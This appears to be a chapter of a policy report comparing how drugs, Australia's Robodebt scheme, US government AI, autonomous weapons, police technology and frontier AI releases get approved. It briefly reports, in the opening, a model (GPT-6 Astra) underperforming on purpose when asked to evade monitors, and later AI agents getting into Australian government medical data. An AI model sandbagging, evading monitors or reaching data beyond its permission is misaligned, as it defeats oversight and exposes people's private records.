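A drug trial compares patients who take the drug with similar patients who don't, and the company normally has to choose its main measure before seeing the results. AI developers sometimes run comparable experiments, but they also rely on tests that change and on staff impressions. Unlike a drug, GPT-6 Astra could also underperform on purpose when researchers told it to evade their monitors.

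An approved drug also stays the same. Each dose of eteplirsen contains the molecule that Sarepta tested, but an AI company can retrain a model or replace its safeguards within weeks, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. Proposals to license AI models the way the FDA approves drugs would have to specify which changes need a new approval.

AI developers also use surrogates. Anthropic's crop-disease exercise stood in for building a biological weapon, much as dystrophin stood in for stronger muscles. But the FDA can order a trial to check whether a surrogate predicts the real outcome, though it sometimes orders the wrong trial. Nobody can ethically run the equivalent trial for a biological weapon. Patients or their parents also agree to take a drug knowing at least some of the risks, whereas the victims of an attack planned with an AI model would not have agreed to any risk.

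## How ministers came to approve Australia's unlawful Robodebt scheme

Senior FDA officials answer to politicians but are not elected. Ministers have a stronger claim to accept a risk on the public's behalf, because voters can remove them if it goes wrong. In March 2015 a committee of Australia's cabinet approved an automated scheme, later known as Robodebt, to recover welfare overpayments. The scheme was unlawful from the start, and under it the government demanded money from hundreds of thousands of people, many of whom owed nothing. The governing coalition won two elections before it admitted that the scheme was unlawful.

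### When elected officials should decide

Elections let voters replace officials who don't share their interests, and give those officials a reason to behave well in the meantime. They also tempt good officials to do what is popular when they know it is wrong. Maskin and Tirole built a model to weigh these effects in *The Politician and the Judge* (2004).

In the model, an official makes one decision before an election and one after it. The official knows the right answer, while voters can only guess. Suppose, with invented figures, that the option voters prefer is right 60% of the time and that 80% of officials share the public's interests. The other 20% always want the wrong option. If voters can't learn before the election whether the first decision was right, the model gives these results:

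| Who decides | Right decisions expected out of two |
|---|---|
| Voters, by referendum | 1.20 |
| An elected official who mainly wants to keep the job | 1.40 |
| An appointed official who cannot lose the job | 1.60 |
| An elected official who cares more about the decision | 1.63 |

A politician who mainly wants to keep her job chooses the popular option at first and follows her own view only after the election, while one who cares more about the decision follows her own view from the start. Voters learn a little about the second politician from her choice and can replace her if it looks wrong, which gives her a slight advantage over the appointed official.

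Elections work much better when the results of a decision arrive quickly. Suppose a politician values staying in office twice as much as getting her way on the first decision. In the model, she is certain to decide correctly if voters have more than a 75% chance of learning the truth before they vote.

Politicians in the model also do less research than appointed officials, because research takes effort and they can follow public opinion without it. Maskin and Tirole therefore favour appointed officials for technical decisions whose results emerge slowly, and for decisions in which the majority is very likely to seriously harm a minority. They favour elected officials for the most important decisions, such as whether to go to war, because a politician is then more likely to care about the outcome than about re-election.

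*Bureaucrats or Politicians?* (Alesina and Tabellini, 2007) instead assumes that politicians only want to do well enough to win re-election, while bureaucrats want to impress their professional peers. If a task depends heavily on talent and nobody knows who has it, extra effort does little for a politician's chances of re-election but still helps a bureaucrat look talented. An earlier version (2004) found that politicians do better than bureaucrats when the public's preferences are uncertain and flexibility is valuable.

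Taken together, the models support using an elected decision-maker when people disagree mainly about values and will see the results soon, and an appointed one when the task is technical and mistakes surface late. Releasing a frontier AI model involves both kinds of question, because how much risk the public should bear is a matter of values and checking whether the AI stays within that limit is technical. Britain divides monetary policy in a similar way, as Alesina and Tabellini point out. Politicians set the inflation target and the Bank of England chooses interest rates to meet it.

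By these standards, the decision on Robodebt was poorly suited to ministers. The scheme's legality was a technical question, its errors took years to establish, and the people it harmed were a minority. But the appointed officials in both models are independent, like judges or central bankers, while the public servants who designed Robodebt wanted to please ministers. Neither model therefore implies that those public servants should have decided instead.

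### How averaging produced false debts

Robodebt used data matching and simple arithmetic, not machine learning. Australian law based benefits on what people actually earned each fortnight, so that they got help when they had little or no work. But the tax office held totals that employers had reported, sometimes covering a whole year. Robodebt divided each total evenly across the fortnights it covered and treated the result as the person's income for each fortnight.

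Suppose a benefit pays $500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar of fortnightly income above $100 (these rates are invented). A woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half, when she claims the full benefit. She reports everything correctly and owes nothing. But her annual income of $26,000 averages $1,000 a fortnight, which would entitle her to only $50, or $450 less than she received. Over 13 fortnights that makes a debt of $5,850, and Robodebt's 10% penalty raises it to $6,435.

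Before Robodebt, staff reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year. They contacted the person, asked employers for details, and used averaging only in limited circumstances. The new scheme covered 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years, most of which were supposed to need no staff. People who didn't reply, or couldn't explain the difference, got a debt based on the average.

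Replying to the letters was difficult. The government's website had told people to keep payslips for six months, but under the scheme they were asked about income from up to five years earlier. Officials left the compliance team's phone number off the letters to make people respond online. In 2015 trials, only about 40% of recipients got in touch, so officials could have predicted that averaging would decide most cases.

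### How the legal advice dropped out of the cabinet papers

The Department of Human Services, which paid benefits, devised the scheme. The Department of Social Services was responsible for the policy and law behind it. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with power to compel evidence, traced the approval in its 2023 report, and its overview appears in Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023). The National Anti-Corruption Commission, or NACC, added details in *Operation Myrtleford* (2026). The proposal reached cabinet in five steps:

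1. In late 2014, lawyers at Social Services warned that averaging might not comply with the law. The department's policy staff gave similar advice.
2. On 12 February 2015, Human Services sent a memo to its minister, Marise Payne, and to Scott Morrison, the social services minister. It reported Social Services' advice that the scheme would need new legislation. Morrison signed it on 20 February, which allowed the departments to develop the proposal and work on the legal changes.
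3. On 27 February, Mark Withnell, a senior manager at Human Services, told two Social Services officials that the revised scheme would not use averaging. To support this claim, he deleted the references to averaging from the draft cabinet proposal and added that the way of assessing income would not change.
4. By 3 March, the draft stated that no legislation was necessary. The heads of both departments later vouched for the proposal.
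5. On 25 March, the cabinet committee that reviews spending approved it, as one of 51 proposals from the social services portfolio.

The ministers had formal authority, but the officials who controlled what they read had most of the real authority.

The savings figures still suggested that the scheme relied on averaging. The February memo had estimated gross savings of $1.2 billion from the three years of files, and the cabinet proposal projected $1.1 billion from the same number of reviews. Without averaging, the scheme could not have saved nearly as much. The Royal Commission therefore thought it "not credible" that anyone closely involved believed the scheme had fundamentally changed.

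The NACC was more charitable to the two officials whom Withnell had misled. It found that they realised before 25 March that averaging remained, but had come to accept that it was the same in principle as the older practice of averaging as a last resort. That may have been an honest mistake, but nobody asked an independent lawyer whether they were right.

By removing the warning, officials also avoided scrutiny in Parliament, where elected representatives were most likely to expose the problem before anyone received a false debt. To make averaging lawful, the government would have had to change the rules retrospectively for people who had already received their benefits. The Royal Commission was certain that this would have met opposition in Parliament and among the public.

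### How the scheme survived its critics

Human Services launched the full online system in September 2016 without properly evaluating the trials. By Christmas it was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to LSJ, a legal magazine. Journalists reported the errors, and critics questioned whether averaging was legal. In January 2017 the department paused the system to fix some of its faults.

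The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, opened an inquiry. The National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) found that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, intentionally misled the inquiry. She left the 2014 legal advice out of the first response. The second response included the advice but falsely suggested that it concerned a different proposal and that Human Services had since adjusted its use of averaging. In April the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme complied with the law, which made Robodebt look more trustworthy than it had before the inquiry, and the department resumed the scheme.

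Human Services had also hired the consultancy PwC to study the scheme's operational problems. The National Anti-Corruption Commission concluded that a senior official, Malisa Golightly, had probably told PwC not to deliver its final report, for fear of a leak. But the minister had already seen the same criticisms in a confidential presentation. Although officials concealed legal advice from ministers in 2015, ministers knew a good deal by 2017 about how badly the scheme worked.

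From 2017, some members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which hears appeals against benefit decisions, ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department did not appeal, and the tribunal did not publish these first-level rulings, so each one helped only the person who brought the case. In 2018 a new head of Human Services raised questions about the scheme's legality with her chief lawyer, but the scheme continued for more than a year afterwards.

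### Whether Morrison should have asked

Under the convention of ministerial responsibility, elected ministers answer to Parliament for what their departments do, even when they are not personally at fault. The convention doesn't settle how much a minister should have known, and the two commissions disagreed about this in Morrison's case.

In *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct* (2026), Morrison blames officials for withholding the advice that the scheme needed legislation. He argues that ministers must be able to rely on their departments, especially on technical matters. The Royal Commission accepted that his department should have warned him. But it pointed out that in February he had signed a memo stating that the scheme needed new legislation, and in March he had taken to cabinet a proposal stating the opposite. It concluded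 that he should have asked why, and that by not doing so he "allowed Cabinet to be misled".

The NACC rejected this conclusion. It reasoned that departments often changed their positions while developing a proposal, and that ministers treated the final version as a guarantee that officials had settled any differences. Morrison was not a lawyer, and the spending committee met for four to six hours at a time over several weeks, working mainly from the finance department's summaries. If he had asked the head of Social Services why the department had changed its position, he would probably have heard that it now understood the scheme better, and he could reasonably have accepted that answer.

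This is a realistic account of a busy cabinet, though much of it rests on Morrison's own testimony. It also weakens the case for approval by ministers, because it implies that even a minister who asked about the scheme's legality would have been misinformed. He would have needed to ask for the written legal advice from 2014. Anyone who compared that advice with the cabinet proposal would have seen that nobody had answered its main objection.

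The commissions also considered different questions. The Royal Commission asked whether Morrison had fulfilled his responsibility as a minister, while the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) had to decide whether he had been dishonest or acted in bad faith. The NACC's finding that he had not been corrupt is persuasive. Its finding that he had no reason to suspect a problem is less persuasive, because the memo he had signed five weeks earlier gave him a reason to suspect one.

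The Royal Commission rejected as untrue Morrison's evidence that officials had told him averaging was an established practice. He now argues that NACC has vindicated that evidence. NACC found that averaging had been used as a last resort, but it expressly declined to decide whether anyone had told him so.

### What happened to the people responsible

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese put the number of victims at more than 500,000 when he released the Royal Commission's report. The Daily Aus' *Crude and cruel* (2023) puts the unlawful debts at over $1.7 billion. Canberra Daily's *Revealed* reports that the scheme has been linked to suicides.

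The government cancelled the debts and refunded what it had collected. In 2021 Justice Bernard Murphy approved the settlement of a class action, under which it paid a further $112 million. He called the scheme a "massive failure of public administration", but saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known it was unlawful. The Royal Commission later uncovered much more, the claimants sought further compensation, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another $475 million. Taxpayers bore these costs, while the people who had run the scheme faced milder consequences:

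| Person | Role | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Scott Morrison | Social services minister who took the proposal to cabinet | Royal Commission found he failed in his responsibility; NACC found no corruption |
| Christian Porter | Later social services minister | Royal Commission criticised his conduct |
| Alan Tudge | Human services minister, 2016–17 | Royal Commission found he abused his power by using recipients' information in the media to discourage criticism |
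| Stuart Robert | Minister when the scheme ended | Royal Commission found he publicly cited figures he knew could not be right |
| Mark Withnell | Senior manager, Human Services | NACC found serious corrupt conduct; no prosecution |
| Serena Wilson | Deputy secretary, Social Services | NACC found serious corrupt conduct; no prosecution |
| Kathryn Campbell | Head of Human Services until 2017 | NACC found no corruption; the public service regulator found 12 breaches of its code of conduct |
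| Catherine Halbert | Senior official, Social Services | NACC found no corruption |
| Annette Musolino | Chief lawyer, Human Services | NACC found no corruption |

Robert and Tudge defended themselves after the Royal Commission reported, according to RealKM's *Robodebt royal commission findings revealed, individuals referred for criminal prosecution*. Robert said he was the minister who had worked hard to get legal advice and close the scheme. Tudge said his lawyers could find no basis for a successful case against him.

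The National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) at first declined to investigate the six people the Royal Commission had referred to it, including Morrison. *National Anti-Corruption Commission drops investigation into six robodebt bureaucrats* (Curtis) reported that NACC declined because the Royal Commission had already examined their conduct fully and NACC could not impose sanctions. NACC's commissioner had declared a conflict of interest involving one of the six, and the agency's inspector ordered a review of how the commissioner had handled it. NACC then began investigating in April 2025.

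It reported in March 2026 and established who had misled whom. It did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors, because their most damaging admissions came in its own hearings and a criminal court could not use them. Without that rule, compelled witnesses might reveal much less. ACOSS (2026), the national welfare council, called the outcome devastating for the victims.

### What elections did, and what ended the scheme

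Voters had no good opportunity to judge the decision before it caused harm. The first election after cabinet approved the scheme was in July 2016, two months before the full launch, and by then Morrison had moved to another ministry. By the next election, in May 2019, critics had been attacking the scheme for more than two years, but the government still insisted that it was lawful, and Morrison, now prime minister, won. Maskin and Tirole warn about this kind of slow feedback, and officials had made it slower by misleading the Ombudsman.

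Public opinion may have encouraged the scheme. In January 2015, Morrison promised to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat". The Royal Commission found that fraud in the welfare system was minuscule, but that politicians from both main parties had long suggested otherwise because doing so was popular. The National Anti-Corruption Commission accepted Morrison's evidence that he never asked officials to avoid legislation. He probably didn't need to, because they already knew he wanted savings and a tough policy.

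The courts did the most to end Robodebt. In 2019, lawyers from Victoria Legal Aid challenged individual debts in the Federal Court, where the government would have had to defend averaging. In September the Solicitor-General, the government's most senior legal adviser on such questions, advised that aspects of averaging were unlawful. In November the government conceded the case of Deanna Amato, whom it had pursued for a debt, and announced that it would stop raising debts from averaged income alone.

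Press reports helped bring about the 2017 pause and the Ombudsman's inquiry, but journalists could not force the government to produce its legal advice. Tribunal members found the debts unlawful two years before the government did, but they could not stop the scheme. The court case stopped it because a ruling would have affected everyone with a similar debt. However, the case depended on someone being willing to sue, and it came more than four years after cabinet approved the scheme.

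Elections mattered more after the harm was done. Labor promised a Royal Commission, won in May 2022 and set one up within months. Without that change of government, the public might never have learned how the legal advice came to be left out of the cabinet papers. A new government has an interest in exposing its opponents' mistakes, which helps establish what happened but does much less to protect the people already harmed.

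The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) makes 57 recommendations, a few of which concern what cabinet sees before it approves a proposal. It recommends that every new proposal state whether it needs a change in the law, include any legal advice on that question, and disclose whether the government's own law office agrees with the advice. It also recommends that departments publish the rules behind automated decisions and that the government consider giving a public body the power to audit those decisions.

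By February 2026 the government had adopted the recommended rules on cabinet proposals, and NACC thought them sufficient. They would probably have stopped Robodebt, because the 2014 legal advice already existed. But they require a department to attach legal advice only if it has obtained some, so officials who expect an unwelcome answer could avoid asking. NACC described a stronger rule, under which no such measure could reach cabinet without a written opinion from an independent lawyer, but did not formally recommend it.

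## Who approves AI in US agencies, armed forces and police departments

In the US, who approves government AI depends on which part of government will use it. In civilian agencies, the official who accepts the risk is often close to the programme requesting the system. Three senior Pentagon officials must sign off on some autonomous weapons. In some cities, the elected council must vote to approve AI for the police.

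### The rules for civilian agencies

The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets the rules for how civilian agencies use AI. The current rules are in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memo also known by its number, M-25-21. They don't cover national security systems, and intelligence agencies are exempt from the main safeguards.

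Those safeguards apply only to high-impact AI, meaning AI whose output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action that significantly affects, among other things, people's rights, safety or access to services. The memo lists 15 categories of use that are presumed to be high-impact, including medical diagnosis, identifying criminal suspects, benefit decisions and federal hiring. An official can decide that a use on the list doesn't meet the definition, but must give written notice to the agency's chief AI officer, who can overrule the decision.

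For each high-impact use, an agency must follow seven minimum practices:

1. Test the system before deployment.
2. Write an impact assessment covering its purpose, its data, its costs and its effects on privacy and civil rights.
3. Monitor the system once it is in use.
4. Train the people who operate it.
5. Provide human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe.
6. Give people a timely human review and a chance to appeal.
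7. Let users and the public comment.

Approval is part of the second practice. Someone in the agency who didn't help develop the system reviews the assessment, and the person accepting the risk gets the reviewer's comments before signing. This is a better order than Anthropic's, whose board normally sees internal criticism after the executives have decided. But OMB wants agencies to make the decision at the "lowest appropriate level", and encourages them to choose someone accountable for what the AI is meant to achieve. That person will know the work well and will probably also want the project to go ahead.

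Each agency must have a chief AI officer with significant expertise in AI. The officer must both promote AI and make sure the agency follows the rules, duties that can conflict. Langevin (2026) adds in *Who Governs Government AI?* that some officers have dedicated staff while others combine the job with unrelated work. Large agencies must also have a governance board, chaired by the deputy secretary or an equivalent official, with members from offices such as legal, privacy and civil rights. The board coordinates policy, but the memo doesn't require it to approve individual uses.

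The chief AI officer can waive any minimum practice for a particular system by finding in writing that following the practice would increase the overall risk or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer can't delegate this power, and must recertify each waiver every year and report it to OMB within 30 days. The agency must normally publish a summary. Small, short pilots are exempt from the minimum practices if the officer certifies them.

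### Few waivers, many other exits

Agencies have disclosed very few waivers. The news site FedScoop contacted 28 agencies around 3 April 2026, the deadline for meeting the minimum practices. It reported in *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* that the Energy Department was one of the few agencies using a waiver. The department had waived independent review for a tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that searches documents for lessons learned. It didn't class the tool as high-impact, so it probably didn't need a waiver. Langevin lists existing waivers at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) and the General Services Administration as undisclosed.

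Extensions have been far more common. By December 2024, under the Biden administration's similar rules, agencies had identified 227 AI uses that affected rights or safety. According to the government's *Executive Order 13960 AI Use Case Inventories Reference*, 206 of these (91%) received extensions of up to a year. Independent evaluation was among the practices agencies most often asked to postpone.

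An agency can also avoid the requirements by deciding that a use isn't high-impact. Agencies reported 3,611 AI uses for 2025 (Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025*, 2026). They labelled about 12% of these high-impact and decided that another 110 were not, although those uses fell into categories presumed to be high-impact under the memo (FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*). Agencies therefore exempted roughly one presumed high-impact use for every four they labelled high-impact.

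Many of those decisions may be right. Around the April deadline, the Energy Department removed the label from two versions of Microsoft's Copilot assistant, and the Environmental Protection Agency removed it from a records system. Neither sounds very dangerous. But an agency that changes a label just as it becomes burdensome invites the same suspicion as an AI company that revises a threshold just before a release.

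The deadline had some effect. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) published compliance details for 90 high-impact uses and withdrew four others from deployment. The Labor Department said it had paused or ended any use that fell short of the requirements. NASA said its only high-impact use had proper guardrails, though its inventory showed that the independent review was unfinished. Homeland Security and Justice, which both use AI in law enforcement, hadn't published updates by the time of FedScoop's report.

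### Whether a human decision makes the AI less important

Most of these arguments depend on what counts as a "principal basis". In August 2026 the government's personnel office, OPM, advised agencies that using AI to evaluate job applicants usually isn't high-impact. According to *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (Alder, 2026), OPM reasoned that an official who independently reviews the data and logic before adopting the AI's work supplies a separate justification for the decision.

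This is reasonable if the review really is independent. But many of the radiologists in the mammogram experiment followed wrong suggestions even though they were qualified to reject them. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, objected that an AI summary or recommendation can strongly affect who gets a job while the tool escapes testing and monitoring.

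Careful review also takes staff. In October an Agriculture Department official called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). An agency without the staff for careful human review shouldn't be able to avoid the safeguards by promising it.

### What the auditors found

Federal computer systems need an authorisation to operate, in which a senior official formally accepts the security risk. *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA* (2026), a report by the Agriculture Department's Office of Inspector General, found that 73 of the department's 82 operational AI uses had started without this authorisation.

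The inspectors also picked eight uses that might be high-impact and asked for the department's assessments. The department had not performed or documented them as required. The inspectors blamed a decision to prioritize AI adoption over security and governance. The department accepted all their recommendations. To keep its inventory of AI uses up to date, it promised a checklist for technology purchases that would let the chief AI officer or a delegate refuse a purchase.

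Other auditors found problems with agencies' basic records of AI, which matter because a chief AI officer can't refuse a system that nobody has reported. The Small Business Administration published its first inventory of AI uses in March 2026, and its officials couldn't explain why it hadn't published one earlier, according to the GAO. The GAO also found that the IRS had left some tools out of its inventory. The VA's inspector general warned that the department's health service had no formal way to track risks from generative AI (FEDagent's *VA Watchdog Flags Patient Safety Risks from AI Use*).

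### Homeland Security's wider waiver

A DHS directive that took effect in September 2026 gives the department's chief AI officer more power than the OMB memo does. The officer can waive any requirement in the directive, including its bans on uses such as improper large-scale surveillance (Wilkinson (2026), in *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*). Tom Bowman, also of the Center for Democracy & Technology, said that a rule that allows its own waiver is not a rule.

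The officer's waiver must comply with law and government-wide policy. But Bowman pointed out that the privacy and civil rights offices don't independently review these waivers, and that DHS doesn't have to notify Congress or the public. OMB's reporting rules might not apply, because they cover waivers of OMB's own minimum practices and the bans are in the department's directive. One official could therefore waive a ban without anyone outside the department learning of it.

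### Two reviews for autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further human action once someone has activated it. The Defense Department's rules are in Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) requires two senior reviews of weapons that aren't exempt:

1. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon.
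2. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the research official, and all three must approve it again.

Each official can block the weapon. If all three reviewed it independently, and each caught 70% of unsafe systems and passed 90% of safe ones like the hypothetical reviewers described earlier, a single stage would pass 2.7% of unsafe weapons and 72.9% of safe ones. In practice the protection is probably weaker, because the officials rely on much of the same evidence and work for the same secretary.

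The directive also specifies when a modified system needs a new approval, a question that AI companies face too. An approved weapon must go through both reviews again if changes to its algorithms, missions, targets, operating environment or expected enemy countermeasures take it outside the original approval, according to the text in the AGORA archive.

Several kinds of weapon are exempt from the reviews. The 2012 version exempted supervised systems that defend crewed bases and vehicles against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle. It also exempted non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment, such as some electronic attacks. The current version keeps similar exemptions. Early research is also exempt, and in 2023 many of the most advanced autonomous systems were still at that stage, as Breaking Defense (2023) pointed out. The deputy secretary of defense can waive either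 review or both "in cases of urgent military need".

The reviews seem to have gone unused for at least their first seven years. Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a Pentagon spokesperson who said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through one. Shortly before the 2023 revision, the think tank CSIS reported in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* that no part of the department had even tried to get a weapon through review, which it took as proof of how demanding the process was. That may be right, but the armed services may also have designed or described their weapons so that they wouldn't need a review. Little is publicly known about any reviews since then.

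The department created a working group in 2023 to advise on which weapons need senior approval (DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023)). Its advice matters because the definitions that determine which weapons the three officials review are still in dispute. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argued in July that the definitions need an update because nobody can agree on what an autonomous weapon is.

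The Pentagon has been reorganising to field such weapons faster. In July Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the creation of a post of manager for unmanned systems, reporting directly to senior leadership (Williams (2026), in *Under new management*). In September he announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston (2026), in *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). An internal memo reported on 2 December set near-term deadlines for establishing it (Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). These changes don't in themselves remove the two reviews, but they give powerful people a stronger interest in getting through them quickly or using the waiver.

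### Police technology and the elected council

Since 2016, more than 20 American cities and counties have passed ordinances that require the police to get the elected council's approval before buying or using surveillance technology. Under a typical ordinance, the police department writes a policy for using the technology and a report on its likely effects. The council holds a public hearing and votes, and the department then reports each year on how it used the technology. In some cities, an advisory board examines the proposal before the council votes. San Francisco's 2019 ordinance also banned city departments from using facial recognition.

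Since 2022, a related California law has required police departments to get their local elected body's approval for a policy on military equipment, including remote-controlled ground robots. San Francisco's best-known vote, on whether police could use these robots to kill, came under this law. The city's police had 17 robots, none of them autonomous and 12 of them working, which they used mainly to inspect bombs and dangerous places.

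Aaron Peskin, the supervisor who led the committee handling the policy, at first added a sentence forbidding the police to use robots as force against anyone. The police replaced it with wording that allowed a robot to kill when lives were in imminent danger and no other use of force would work as well. Peskin accepted that such cases could arise. In 2016, police in Dallas had used a robot carrying explosives to kill a gunman who had shot five officers dead.

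On 29 November 2022 the Board of Supervisors, the city's elected council, approved the policy by 8 votes to 3. It first amended the policy to require officers to try or rule out other tactics, and to let only a few of the most senior officers make the decision. The police said they had no plans to put guns on robots but might send a robot carrying an explosive charge to stop a mass shooter.

San Francisco's ordinances need two votes, and the second is usually a formality. In the week between the votes, the board's initial approval of lethal force by robots made news around the world, civil liberties groups organised against the policy, and protesters gathered outside City Hall, joined by some of the supervisors who had voted no. Gordon Mar, a supervisor who had voted yes, said he regretted it and worried about the precedent for other cities. On 6 December the board banned lethal force by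 robots for the time being and sent the question back to committee.

Between the votes, the supervisors learned how strongly many people objected, but nothing new about the robots. Strong public objection is a good reason for an elected body to change its mind about when the police may kill, but not about whether a robot works. The delay gave people a chance to object, which Robodebt's victims didn't have before Australia's cabinet approved the scheme.

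### How often councils and advisory boards refuse

The evidence on how often councils refuse police requests comes mostly from well-known cases, so it is too limited to calculate a rate like those for the FDA's advisory committees. In these cases, councils usually approve what the police want, sometimes with conditions. In September 2022, for example, San Francisco's supervisors voted 7–4 to let police watch live video from private security cameras in some circumstances, but only for a 15-month trial.

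San Diego passed its ordinance after residents discovered that streetlights the city had installed to save energy and study traffic also had cameras, which the police were using in investigations. In 2023 the police asked for new streetlight cameras with licence-plate readers. The city's Privacy Advisory Board recommended rejecting the proposal and put its objections on the public record, but it had no veto, and the council approved the cameras.

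Oakland has had a Privacy Advisory Commission since 2016, and it often negotiates over a policy before the council votes. These negotiations may change a proposal considerably, even if the council's minutes show a simple approval. In 2022 Oakland's police also considered arming a robot with a shotgun for emergencies. They dropped the idea after members of a separate civilian oversight body questioned it and the press reported it, so the council never had to refuse. A count of council votes would leave out such changes and dropped plans, just as the surveillance court's count of final applications leaves out those the government has withdrawn.

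### How the three arrangements compare

| | Civilian agencies | Autonomous weapons | Police technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves | The official who accepts the risk | Three senior officials, twice | The elected council |
| Expertise | Knows the programme, but may know little about AI | Large technical and legal staff | Little of its own; relies on police and any advisory board |
| Publicity | Public inventories, with gaps | Very little | Public papers, hearings and votes |
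| Ability to say no | Formally strong, but the official may want the project | Strong, unless the weapon is exempt or has a waiver | Strong, but councils seldom use it |

The Pentagon's approvers have the best technical support and the least public scrutiny. A city council has the reverse, so it is better suited to deciding questions of value, such as whether a robot may kill, than to judging whether a licence-plate reader is accurate. The memo requires federal agencies to have an independent reviewer and a public inventory, which could have combined expertise with public scrutiny. But the reviewer is a colleague, and the person who signs the approval can be the one whose programme needs the system.

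All three approvers also depend on others to refer cases to them. Agency staff decide whether to call a use high-impact, the armed services describe their own weapons, and San Diego's police were using the streetlight cameras before the council had a policy for them.

### The complaint about delay

Officials and police officers who complain about slow approval have a fair point. Eric Ueland, a senior OMB official, said that government purchasing and security checks often take so long that agencies can get only outdated technology. OPM's chief information officer complained of "overly cautious" agencies that treated every use of AI in hiring as high-impact. If an AI tool would help veterans get care sooner, months of paperwork also harm them, usually without their knowledge.

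The military's case is stronger still, because an enemy can change its drones in weeks and troops may die while a defence against them waits for approval. In October a spokesperson for the Pentagon's counter-drone task force said it would not accept "a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat" (Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). In November Hegseth issued a corrected memo to speed up the department's historically long approvals for buying and fielding counter-drone weapons (Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). But the complaint is about approvals for buying and fielding in general, and Directive 3000.09 exempts some defensive weapons and allows an urgent waiver. The complaint is therefore weaker evidence against the two senior reviews.

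Cities have had review backlogs. San Diego's ordinance covered technology the police already owned as well as new purchases, and officials counted more than 300 items that might need review. The council extended the deadline and later narrowed the ordinance. San Francisco's voters went further in March 2024, when they passed a measure that lets police use new surveillance technology for up to a year before seeking approval of a policy for it. By then the technology may be part of daily police work, and it will be much harder to refuse approval.

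Approval rules don't explain every delay. Federal agencies had known since March 2024 roughly which practices they would need, and some still weren't ready two years later. At the Agriculture Department, 73 AI uses went ahead without the authorisation they were missing. The OMB memo sensibly encourages agencies to save time by streamlining approvals for closely related uses with similar risks. San Diego could likewise have approved its routine equipment in groups, which would have left the council and its advisory board more time for the streetlight cameras.

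## Approval by regulators, auditors and delegated certifiers

AI companies mostly approve their own releases. When OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, Jackson thought the decision was probably right but objected to a private company making it. A company that delays a model loses customers, and some OpenAI users had already promised to switch to Anthropic. Even if OpenAI behaves well, the companies trailing it have strong reasons to ignore safety concerns. OpenAI had also been slow to disclose its failures, and apparently didn't tell officials for weeks after its AI agents got into Australian government medical data. Jackson therefore wanted governments to assess new models and decide whether they are safe enough to release.

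The argument about incentives is strong, because most of the people a dangerous model could hurt are not its developer's customers and can't punish the developer by leaving. A licence would also bind every American company at once, which would largely answer Anthropic's objection to stopping alone, although Chinese developers could carry on. Jackson doesn't show that officials would make better decisions than companies do.

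Others want government to set the rules without necessarily approving each model. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a campaign group, joined more than a dozen other organisations in asking Senate leaders for binding safety standards, mandatory independent audits, and more examination of models before both internal and external deployment (ARI, 2026).

### Objections to a government licence

Governments may not know enough to decide whether to approve a deployment. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) raises this concern about a proposed federal approval requirement, which would be run by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body. The requirement would be effective only if CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. Otherwise, officials would have to accept the company's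 own analysis. But because there are only about five frontier laboratories, the institute thinks government testing could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.

Licensing is also slow. Under the FDA's usual target of at least ten months, a developer that submitted a model on 3 September 2026, the day GPT-6 Astra came out, would wait until July 2027 for a decision, and the model would probably be obsolete by then. A short legal deadline would help, but it could lead to hurried reviews, as with the FDA's priority vouchers. Reviewers could finish sooner without being less thorough if they started while the company was still training the model.

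The cost of approval favours large companies. If each approval cost $10 million (an invented figure), it would take 0.1% of a company's annual revenue if that revenue were $10 billion, and 20% if it were $50 million. OpenAI once advocated licensing for powerful models, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, and critics suspected that it wanted to keep out competitors. Exempting weaker models would spare most small companies, but not a start-up close to catching up with the leaders.

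The last objection is that officials may serve the industry they regulate or use their power politically. The Commerce Department's June order against Anthropic suggests that this danger is real and exists even without a licensing law. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), one licensing bill would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. A law could at least require officials to give written reasons and let companies appeal to a court, so the risk of political misuse is a better reason to write the rules down than to leave release decisions to companies.

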